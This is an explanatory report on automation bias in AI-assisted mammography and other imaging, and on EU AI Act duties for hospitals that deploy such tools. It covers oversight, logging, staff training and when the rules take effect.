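# Human oversight of diagnostic imaging AI in hospitals: the AI Act's duties and the evidence on automation bias

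## How hospitals use AI to read medical images, and what automation bias is

Diagnostic imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, mammograms, CT scans and other medical images for signs of disease, such as a cancer, a fracture or an aneurysm. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's public list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,400 entries by the end of 2025, and that radiology is its largest specialty. The European Union's AI Act treats most diagnostic imaging AI as high-risk. From August 2028, the Act will require hospitals, as "deployers" of the software, to assign competent people to oversee it. The Act also names automation bias as a danger these people should know about. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, over other evidence,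 even when the automation is wrong.

Whether a person can catch the software's errors depends a good deal on when they see its output and in what form. Breast screening best shows the range of possible arrangements, because researchers have tried almost all of them there on large numbers of women.

### The path of a mammogram

A screening mammogram usually consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast, from a woman without symptoms. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that in most organised European programmes two radiologists read the images, and a consensus or arbitration step settles the doubtful cases. In this report, "reader" means the clinician who interprets the image. In Germany the two readers work independently. If either finds something suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman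 (invite her back) for ultrasound, further X-ray views or an MRI scan.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Of every 1,000, about 118 had their mammograms reviewed at a consensus conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 were found to have breast cancer.

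### Where the software enters

In the simplest arrangement, the software marks the image while the radiologist is looking at it. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, call this a concurrent overlay. The radiologist sees outlined regions or a heat map, often with a suspicion score, which one product gives on a scale from 0 to 100. The radiologist alone makes the decision and can ignore all of these marks. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*) allow radiologists to overrule the findings without giving a reason in the report. The same article includes two cases that show how much the marks can change radiologists' decisions. Four of 14 radiologists recalled a woman with cancer when they read unaided, and 11 of 14 did so with the software. For a woman without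 cancer, recalls fell from 12 of 14 to seven. These cases were selected, so they don't show the average effect.

A hospital can also hide the software's output until the reader has assessed the examination. The German sites used a "safety net" in which the radiologist first read the examination without marks. An alert appeared only if she judged it unsuspicious and the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert outlined the region, and she could accept or reject the suggestion. In the Scottish GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), the output stayed hidden until both readers and any arbitration had finished. Human reviewers then looked again at the 1,345 examinations that the software would have recalled and the humans had not. They recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom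 had cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which used the software as an independent third reader. Examinations above a set score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and the conference made the final decision.

AI software can sort examinations before anyone reads them. The German software tagged 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the worklist, but radiologists still read them and could still send them to consensus. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many people would read it. According to Sossavi and colleagues, examinations scoring 1 to 7 went to one reader without the software's marks, those scoring 8 or 9 to one reader with marks, and those scoring 10 to two readers with marks. The single reader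 of a low-scoring examination can still recall the woman, but no colleague checks for mistakes. Scores of this type separate cancers from healthy breasts well, though far from perfectly. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports a top score of 10 for 92.7% of cancers found at screening, 40.0% of interval cancers (those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one) and 9.1% of examinations with a negative outcome.

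When software replaces one of the two readers, it classifies each case as recall or no recall at a fixed threshold, and one radiologist does the same. In the most common version, a second radiologist or a consensus meeting settles any disagreement. People can therefore overrule the software when it differs from the first reader, but nobody else checks the images if both miss a cancer. Some researchers have also modelled a stricter rule, under which a positive result from either the software or the radiologist triggers a recall, so the radiologist cannot cancel the software's false alarms. A British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing software in place of the second reader, as Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

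In some workflows, no human reads some of the images. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a Spanish trial of 31,000 women in which the AI strategy classed examinations scoring 1 to 7, about 70% of the total, as normal without a radiologist. People then control the software by choosing the threshold, auditing it and being able to switch it off. In MASAI, by contrast, at least one radiologist still read every examination, as its first author, Jessie Gommers, stressed in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

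### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that readers with AI support in MASAI reached a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5%. The breakdown below applies these rates to 10,000 women of whom 80 have cancer, roughly the proportion in that trial.

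| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 64 | 149 | 213 |
| Not recalled | 16 | 9,771 | 9,787 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The recall rate, meaning the share of women called back, is 213 in 10,000, or 2.1%. (In machine learning, "recall" means sensitivity.) Even at this high specificity, only 64 of the 213 recalled women, or 30%, have cancer. The overall share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of performance, because a reader who cleared every woman without looking at her images would be right 99.2% of the time and would find no cancer.

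Radiologists often record their verdict using BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Category 0 means the assessment is incomplete and needs more images. Category 1 is negative, and category 2 is benign. Category 3 is probably benign, with at most a 2% chance of cancer. Category 4 is suspicious, with a chance between 2% and 95%. Category 5 is highly suggestive of cancer, and category 6 is cancer already proved by biopsy. The category guides the next step in care but is not a diagnosis. Some software proposes a category alongside a heat map. A wrong proposal of category 2 gives the radiologist a complete verdict, which a missing outline does not. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes an experiment that used wrong proposals of this kind.

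Cancer is rare among screened women. Sossavi and colleagues give a typical rate of 0.5% in European programmes that screen every two years, and the rate in the study populations in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* ranged from 0.64% to 1.22%. Misses by the software are rarer still, because they require both a cancer and a failure to flag it. At the German sites, screening found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged "normal", or about one in 5,800. A radiologist who read 10,000 examinations a year, with the same share tagged "normal", would see about one such cancer annually. The true number of misses is higher, because both the software and the readers miss some cancers that surface only later, and radiologists can't learn from those misses at the time.

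The same data show that overriding a "normal" tag rarely finds a cancer. Consensus conferences recalled 3,067 women despite the tag, and 45 of them had cancer, or one in 68, compared with about one in seven among all recalls. Readers see false alarms constantly, however; in GEMINI, the extra review found one cancer for every 122 examinations the software had flagged. Readers therefore get plenty of practice at rejecting wrong marks but hardly any at noticing that a mark is missing.

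### Automation bias in the cockpit

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots in "glass cockpits", where computers had taken over work such as calculating routes and diagnosing faults. With colleagues, they defined automation bias in *Automation Bias* as the errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid did not alert them to it, from errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite other evidence.

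*Automation*, Skitka's study for NASA, describes an experiment that separated these errors from ordinary inattention. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

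Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, against 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. The events were identical for both groups, so the aid's presence caused the difference. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. An imperfect aid can raise total performance and still cause errors that unaided people would rarely make, and much of the dispute about AI in radiology is about how to weigh those errors against the overall gain. The rates do not carry over to hospitals, because the participants were students earning course credit and their aid failed on 12 events in 100, far more often than screening software misses a cancer.

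In radiology, a reader makes an error of commission by recalling a healthy woman because the software outlined a harmless calcification, and an error of omission by passing over a tumour because the software left it unmarked. Which of these errors can occur depends on how the work is arranged. An overlay of the software's marks on the image can lead to both. If the output appears only after the reader has reached an independent verdict, it can't influence that verdict, but it can still lead the reader to abandon a correct one. If no human reads the image, a missed cancer is an error of the software alone and not automation bias, which requires a person whose judgment the software could sway.

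Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means not checking an automated system closely enough to see it fail. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Automation bias concerns the decision itself and can affect someone who is paying attention. For example, a radiologist may study a marked region carefully and still give the mark too much weight. The two overlap in errors of omission. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of research on both, found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

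The German reading times show how hard the distinction is to draw in practice. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The difference could equally be due to complacency or to a sensible response to easier images. Eisemann and colleagues could not determine which from their data, because they could measure times only in the group with AI support.

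### The opposite error, and appropriate reliance

People also trust machines too little. In an influential 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who do the remaining work. As an example of disuse, Lee and See describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. In radiology, giving an AI's output less weight than its accuracy warrants is called automation neglect.

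Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, make the contrast precise by treating a reading as an update of probabilities. Suppose that a radiologist, from the image and the patient's history, puts the chance of disease at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The software then returns a result that is nine times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent, over and above what the radiologist has already seen. In a simplified version of their model,

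new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^*b*,

where *b* is the weight that the radiologist gives to the software. With the correct weight, *b* = 1, the odds become 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. With *b* = 0.5 the probability reaches only 25%, which is automation neglect. With *b* = 1.5 it climbs to 75%, which is automation bias. On this definition a reader can be biased even when the software happens to be right, because the fault lies in the weight and not in the outcome. Aviation researchers, by contrast, counted errors. Some of the disagreement between later studies comes from this difference in what they measure.

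Both failings can occur in the same profession, and perhaps in the same person on different cases. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount valid findings. The desired middle is usually called appropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has no settled definition of the term, but quotes a common one, under which people rely appropriately when they agree with the AI where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues for measuring this by counting cases. The scheme includes only cases where the person's first verdict differs from the AI's advice and one of the two is correct.

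| First verdict | AI advice | Person keeps the verdict | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Each row gives one score. The first is how often the radiologist keeps a correct answer when the AI is wrong, and the second is how often the radiologist switches from a wrong answer when the AI is right. A radiologist who always switches to the AI's answer scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and one who never switches scores 1 and 0. Calculating these scores requires a record of the radiologist's answer before they see the AI's, which an overlay does not provide.

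Counting every accepted false alert as over-reliance judges radiologists by hindsight. At the German sites, the safety net showed 2,233 alerts and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other 873 acceptances would mostly count as over-reliance, because the first verdict of "unsuspicious" appears to have been right. But accepting an alert meant a second look and at most a recall, and the radiologists could not know in advance which alerts would lead to a diagnosis. A radiologist can follow a sound policy and still be wrong in many single cases, so a hospital that wants to judge its radiologists has to consider how much harm each kind of error does as well as how many errors they make.

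### Proposed causes

Psychologists have offered several explanations for automation bias, and each implies a different remedy. The oldest is that people rely on an automated cue to save the effort of checking the gauges or searching the whole breast. If so, errors should increase under time pressure and heavy caseloads. Skitka's experiment only partly supports this explanation. Students with the aid reported no less effort than the others and did no better at the joystick task, so any effort they saved by not checking did not show up in either measure.

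Radiologists may come to trust screening software because they seldom see it miss a cancer. If so, their reliance should grow over a run of correct outputs and drop after a visible failure. The early evidence doesn't fit this explanation well either. Students in Skitka's study thought that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, yet they still made errors by relying on it. Overestimating a machine therefore cannot fully explain why people defer to it.

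Parasuraman and Manzey explain automation bias mainly through attention. They argue that automation changes where people look and how deeply they process what they see, and that a person may even look at contrary evidence without taking it in. This suggests that an outline on a mammogram draws the reader's eyes to one region and away from the rest of the image, so the abnormalities readers miss should be concentrated outside the marks. Eye tracking can test this directly.

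The remaining hypothesis is that people feel less responsible when they share responsibility. Students in Skitka's experiment who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, but this correlation does not show which came first. Another experiment in the same report compared 144 students working alone or in crews of two. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error. Double reading is different because German radiologists judge the image independently before they confer, but the result is a reason not to assume that a second reader provides an independent check when both readers see the same marks.

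## What the AI Act requires of a hospital that uses an AI image reader

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It splits responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a mammography tool, the provider is usually the device manufacturer and the deployer is the hospital. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the Act's high-risk rules and softened a training duty that already applied to hospitals.

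The hospital's main duties are in Article 26. They depend heavily on Articles 13 and 14, which bind the manufacturer, because hospital staff can oversee a tool only with the information and controls the manufacturer gives them.

### Why most imaging software is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(2) covers systems whose purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. Image readers usually qualify under Article 6(1), which covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) break Article 6(1) into two conditions. The system must be a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which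 an independent body checks it before it goes on sale.

Section A of Annex I lists the EU regulations on medical devices (2017/745, the MDR) and in vitro diagnostics (2017/746, the IVDR). Software that looks for cancer on mammograms is a medical device in its own right, so it meets the first condition whether or not it is also a safety component. Whether AI is a safety component matters more when it is built into a scanner. Since the Omnibus, a feature that serves only convenience or efficiency, such as arranging images on the screen, does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health.

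A device's risk class determines whether it needs a third-party assessment. The MDR has four main classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Under its Rule 11, software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a decision based on that information could cause serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Manufacturers of devices in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products.

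Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which the national device authorities sit, says that devices in classes IIa, IIb and III meet the conditions of Article 6(1) for high-risk status, while ordinary class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, do not (MDCG 2025-6). The law firm Taylor Wessing gives diagnostic imaging as an example of software that typically needs a notified body. Lawyers disagree about class I, and the firm Osborne Clarke concludes that a manufacturer cannot use self-certification to argue its software out of high-risk status. This disagreement matters little for image readers, since Rule 11 leaves almost none of them in class I.

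Software that a hospital develops for itself is a more important exception. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets health institutions make and use their own devices without a notified body if they meet several conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. MDCG places these devices outside Article 6(1) of the AI Act. A university hospital that trains its own fracture detector may therefore have none of the high-risk duties, although its radiologists can over-rely on it just as easily as on a commercial one.

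### What the manufacturer must provide

Article 13 requires the manufacturer to supply instructions for use that state the tool's intended purpose, the accuracy a hospital can expect and the known circumstances that could lower it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance in particular groups of patients and the kind of images the tool needs. They must describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the tool's logs. The Act does not specify which accuracy figures to give. A screening unit would learn much less from a single overall figure than from sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it plans to use, broken down by breast density and type of scanner.

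Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The manufacturer can build oversight measures into the software, for instance by hiding its marks until the radiologist has entered a verdict, or can specify measures for the hospital to carry out. Under Article 14(4), the manufacturer must deliver the tool in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

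- (a) understand what the tool can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware that people may rely or over-rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

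Point (b) requires only that overseers be aware of automation bias, not that they resist it. No other article sets a level of performance they must reach, such as a minimum share of the software's errors to catch. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy from the AI system, but not from the radiologist and the system together. Article 14 sets a fixed human procedure only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the Act has no equivalent for a cancer finding.

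A person can be aware of automation bias and still show it. The students in Skitka's flight experiment relied too much on their aid even though they knew it could fail.

Article 14 can also be read more strictly. It requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A court could decide that a display that predictably leads radiologists to miss unmarked tumours does not allow effective oversight, whatever warnings the manual contains. The Court of Justice has not yet had to rule on this. The MDR supports the stricter reading, because it requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors and to take account of users' training. Like Article 14, however, it sets no figure for how many software errors users must catch.

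Technical standards could make these duties more concrete. If a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, its product is legally presumed to comply. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The others, including the one planned for human oversight, were still in development.

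Hospitals also lack official guidance on Article 26. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. In them, the Commission said that guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers would come later, but none appear to have followed. The Omnibus requires the Commission to cover Article 26 as well but gives no date. It sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how to comply with both the AI Act and product laws such as the MDR. The timing of the final classification guidelines is also uncertain. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* expects them by the end of 2026, whereas SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* finds no formal timetable.

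### Article 26, paragraph by paragraph

Most of the twelve paragraphs of Article 26, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 26* page, apply to a hospital that uses a high-risk image reader.

**Instructions for use (paragraph 1).** The hospital must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff use the tool according to its instructions. The instructions therefore determine which of the workflows in the previous section the hospital may use. If the manufacturer describes the tool as an aid for a radiologist who reads every examination, the hospital may not let it clear examinations that nobody reads.

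Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's obligations. Substantial modifications include changes to the purpose for which the system passed its assessment. A hospital that reconfigures a reading aid to replace the second reader could therefore become responsible for the conformity assessment.

Under paragraph 2, the hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms. For an image reader, a sensible interpretation is that the overseer can read the images without help, has learned how this particular tool fails, may overrule it without asking a manager and has enough time to do so. Paragraph 3 lets the hospital decide how to organise its staff and resources to carry out the manufacturer's oversight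 measures.

Article 26 does not specify whether the overseer is the radiologist who reads each image or someone who monitors the system's results over months. Article 14(4) seems to require both. Only the radiologist reading a patient's image is there to override a wrong mark. Noticing unexpected performance usually takes results from many patients, because a single radiologist sees too few of the software's misses to tell that it is getting worse.

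The Act also does not specify how many radiologists must read an examination, so it neither requires double reading nor forbids a programme like the one in the Spanish trial, where no radiologist read the low-scoring examinations. The manufacturer would have to provide for that use and show that people could still oversee the system effectively, and other laws might prohibit such a programme.

**Input data (paragraph 4).** The hospital must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. Hospitals control the scanner, the imaging protocol and the choice of patients, among other things. Suppose a manufacturer validated its software on standard two-dimensional mammograms from three makes of scanner, and its instructions exclude women with breast implants. A hospital that used a fourth make, or ran the software on images of women with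 implants, would risk breaching this paragraph even if its radiologists oversaw every result.

**Monitoring, suspension and incidents (paragraph 5).** The hospital must monitor the tool according to the instructions and, where relevant, send information to the manufacturer. If it has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when staff use it correctly, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the manufacturer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. For medical devices, that authority is normally the one that already supervises them under the MDR. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the manufacturer first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

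The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death or serious harm to a person's health. One missed cancer may not qualify. All screening software misses some cancers, and a miss within the manufacturer's declared error rate is arguably not a malfunction. But "indirectly" could cover a case in which a radiologist trusted a wrong "normal" tag and the patient started treatment a year late as a result. A cluster of misses on images from one new scanner is an easier case, because it points to a risk that will continue until somebody switches the tool off.

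Article 73 of the AI Act requires manufacturers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because they already report harm to health under the MDR. Article 26(5) does not limit hospitals' reporting in the same way, so a cautious hospital would report to both the manufacturer and the authority and let them decide which procedure applies.

**Logs (paragraph 6).** The hospital must keep the tool's automatic logs that are under its control for a period appropriate to the tool's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. With cloud software, the vendor may hold the logs, so the hospital's control over them depends on the contract. For a screening tool, the appropriate period is probably at least a full screening interval. In a programme that invites women every two years, an interval cancer can surface almost two years after the mammogram,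 and a hospital that had deleted its logs after six months could no longer establish what the software had shown the reader.

A hospital may not be able to detect automation bias even from complete logs. The Act requires logging that helps to identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not expressly require a record of what the radiologist concluded before seeing the software's output. The reliance scores in the previous section depend on that record.

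**Informing staff (paragraph 7).** Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, an employer must tell the workers' representatives and the affected workers about it. For an image reader, the affected workers would include the radiologists and probably the radiographers who take the images.

Annex III separately treats AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so a hospital needs to be careful if it uses AI to judge its radiologists. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude from this category systems that serve purely medical or safety reasons, and systems that support workers by flagging possible mistakes to them and nobody else in the organisation. An AI system that ranked radiologists by how often they disagreed with the image reader, and sent the ranking to the head of department, might well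 be high-risk.

Paragraph 8 requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems and forbids them to use a system that is missing from the EU's database of high-risk AI. This prohibition makes sense only for Annex III systems, because the database and the registration duties in Article 49 concern those systems. It should therefore not stop a public hospital from using an image reader that is an ordinary medical device, which manufacturers do not enter in the database. Paragraph 9 requires hospitals to use the manufacturer's Article 13 information when they carry out a data protection impact assessment. Paragraph 10 concerns police use of biometric identification. Paragraph 12 requires hospitals to cooperate with the authorities. People often make mistakes about paragraph 11, which concerns informing those affected by AI-assisted decisions.

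### Duties that ordinary image readers do not trigger

Article 26(11) requires a hospital to tell patients that it uses high-risk AI in their care only if the system is one "referred to in Annex III". The duty does not apply to an ordinary mammography or fracture tool, which is high-risk because of Annex I. Many summaries of the Act, including the short one at the top of the European Commission's page on Article 26, suggest that the duty covers all high-risk AI.

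Article 27 requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written analysis of whom a system could harm and how the organisation will respond. A hospital that buys an ordinary image reader does not have to carry one out, whether it is public or private, because the article covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2). An introductory note to the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the assessment as compulsory whenever public authorities use high-risk systems. That description omits the Article 6(2) limit, and it leaves out the private organisations providing public services that Article 27 also binds.

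Emergency triage is different because point 5(d) of Annex III covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Draft examples on the European Commission's information platform include AI that prioritises patients in an emergency department without performing clinical assessment or diagnostic functions. Software that spots a suspected brain haemorrhage on a CT scan and moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list performs a diagnostic function, so it seems to fall outside this example. But the examples are not exhaustive, and the Omnibus acknowledges that one system can fall under both Annex III and a product law. A hospital that uses such software should ask the manufacturer how it has classified the product.

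| | Ordinary image reader (Annex I) | Emergency triage system (Annex III) |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties begin | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight, monitoring and logs (Article 26) | Yes | Yes |
| Informing patients (Article 26(11)) | No | Yes, if it makes or assists decisions about them |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | No | Yes, for public bodies and private providers of public services |
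| Registration of use by public authorities | No | Yes |

The division produces some odd results. Another of the Commission's draft examples is software that public authorities use to invite people for preventive screening, such as mammograms, and to check whether they are eligible. This software is high-risk under Annex III. A screening programme might therefore have to tell a woman that AI helped decide whether to invite her, although the AI Act would not require it to tell her that AI had read her mammogram.

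### Staff training and fines

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to every hospital that uses AI, whatever the system's risk level. From February 2025 it required deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. The measures must take account of these people's knowledge, experience and training, and of the patients on whom they will use the system. The new text does not require deployers to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The European Commission had proposed removing the duty from organisations, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this weaker form, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

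After the change, Article 26(2) will still require people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training. A general online course about AI might satisfy Article 4 for a receptionist, but it would not prepare a radiologist to recognise the cancers that a particular product tends to miss.

Article 99 allows fines for breaches of Article 26 of up to €15 million or, for an undertaking, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, which include many private imaging practices, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this lower ceiling to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as enterprises above that size with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Each member state decides how far its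 authorities can fine public bodies, so public hospitals in different countries may face different penalties for the same breach. The €15 million ceiling does not apply to Article 4. National law sets the penalty for breaching that article, which may be only a warning.

### When the duties begin, and for which tools

The original Act would have applied the high-risk rules to AI medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 August 2028, mainly because the standards and national authorities were not ready. A pending reform of the MDR could still move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, in which case Article 26 would not apply to them directly.

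The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit duties that duplicate the MDR, including those in Articles 13 and 14 but not those in Article 26. The hospital's duties would therefore stay in place even if the Commission reduced the manufacturer's. Equivalent protection under the MDR would have to replace anything the Commission removed. The Commission must adopt the necessary rules by 2 August 2027, not 2028 as Orrick states.

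Article 111(2) exempts the operators of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the rules took effect, unless the system's design changes significantly after that date. "Operators" include deployers, so the exemption covers hospitals as well as manufacturers.

Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, a tool's exemption depends on when the first unit of its "type and model" reached the EU market, not on when the hospital bought it. Later units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A manufacturer could therefore launch a mammography tool in July 2028 and sell it for years, and private hospitals could use it without ever coming under Article 26. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not themselves binding.

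How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Article 111(2) does not define the term, but a recital in the original Act equates it in substance with a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A security patch should not qualify. Replacing the neural network with one trained on new data probably would, unless the manufacturer had planned the change and a notified body had assessed it in advance. Imaging companies update their software often, so the exemption may be short-lived except for products that their makers have stopped improving.

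For public authorities, the exemption for old tools is temporary. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030. This deadline does not give public hospitals two extra years for new tools.

The Act does not define "public authority", so whether a public hospital is one is unsettled. In its draft guidelines on Annex III, the European Commission borrows a test from *Fish Legal*, a 2013 judgment of the Court of Justice about access to environmental information. Under that test, a body is a public authority if the state set it up under public law and only the state can dissolve it. A body can also qualify if it performs services of public interest and has special powers that private parties lack.

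A German university hospital founded by state statute and a Swedish hospital run directly by a regional government would probably both pass this test. A municipal hospital organised as a limited company is a harder case, because treating patients does not usually require special powers. A private clinic that treats publicly insured patients would probably not pass. Article 27 supports a narrow reading of "public authorities", because it refers to "bodies governed by public law" and to private entities that provide public services, which together cover far more hospitals.

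The phrase "intended to be used by" is also unclear. Under the Act, the manufacturer defines a system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A tool meant for radiology departments in general is not designed specifically for public authorities, but a company that sells it to a state hospital can hardly deny that it intends the hospital to use it. Until a court or the Commission settles these points, public hospitals would be wise to plan for 2030.

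### What binds hospitals before then

Several other laws already govern how hospitals use image readers. The MDR requires devices to be properly installed and maintained, and used only for their intended purpose. National rules for operators add detail. Germany's ordinance on operating medical devices, for example, allows only people with the necessary training, or knowledge and experience, to use a device. For X-rays and CT scans, Directive 2013/59/Euratom makes a doctor or another qualified practitioner clinically responsible for each exposure, including evaluating the result. Radiologists also have a professional duty of care to the patient, whether or not software suggested the finding.

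The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers part of what the AI Act leaves out. It requires a hospital to tell patients how it uses their data, to assess the risks of processing health data on a large scale and to have a contract with any vendor that processes images for it. The Omnibus leaves these duties in place.

The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect people. A programme that cleared mammograms without a human reader would have to consider this restriction. The Court of Justice widened it in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, where it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. It is an open question whether the same reasoning applies to a cancer score that a radiologist almost always follows, which makes automation bias relevant to data protection as well as to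 patient safety.

### A hospital that buys one tool in 2027 and another in 2029

Suppose a hospital installs a mammography tool in March 2027, a class IIb device that the manufacturer first sold in 2025. From the first day, the hospital must support its staff's AI literacy, follow the device's instructions and comply with data protection law. The high-risk rules take effect on 2 August 2028, but they do not apply to a private hospital's use of this model, because it was on the market before that date. If the manufacturer replaces the neural network in 2029 and the change is significant, the new version comes under those rules. The hospital then needs named overseers, monitoring and a policy on logs before it starts using that version.

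If the hospital buys a second tool in 2029 and the model is new to the EU market that year, every relevant duty in Article 26 applies from the first use. If the manufacturer instead launched the model in 2026 and has not significantly changed it, a private hospital has no duties under Article 26, even though it bought the tool after the rules took effect.

| Tool | When Article 26 applies to a private hospital | When Article 26 applies to a public authority |
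|---|---|---|
| Bought 2027, design unchanged | Not at all | By 2 August 2030 |
| Bought 2027, significantly redesigned in 2029 | From the new version | From the new version |
| Bought 2029, on the market since 2026, design unchanged | Not at all | By 2 August 2030 |
| Bought 2029, new to the market that year | From first use | From first use |

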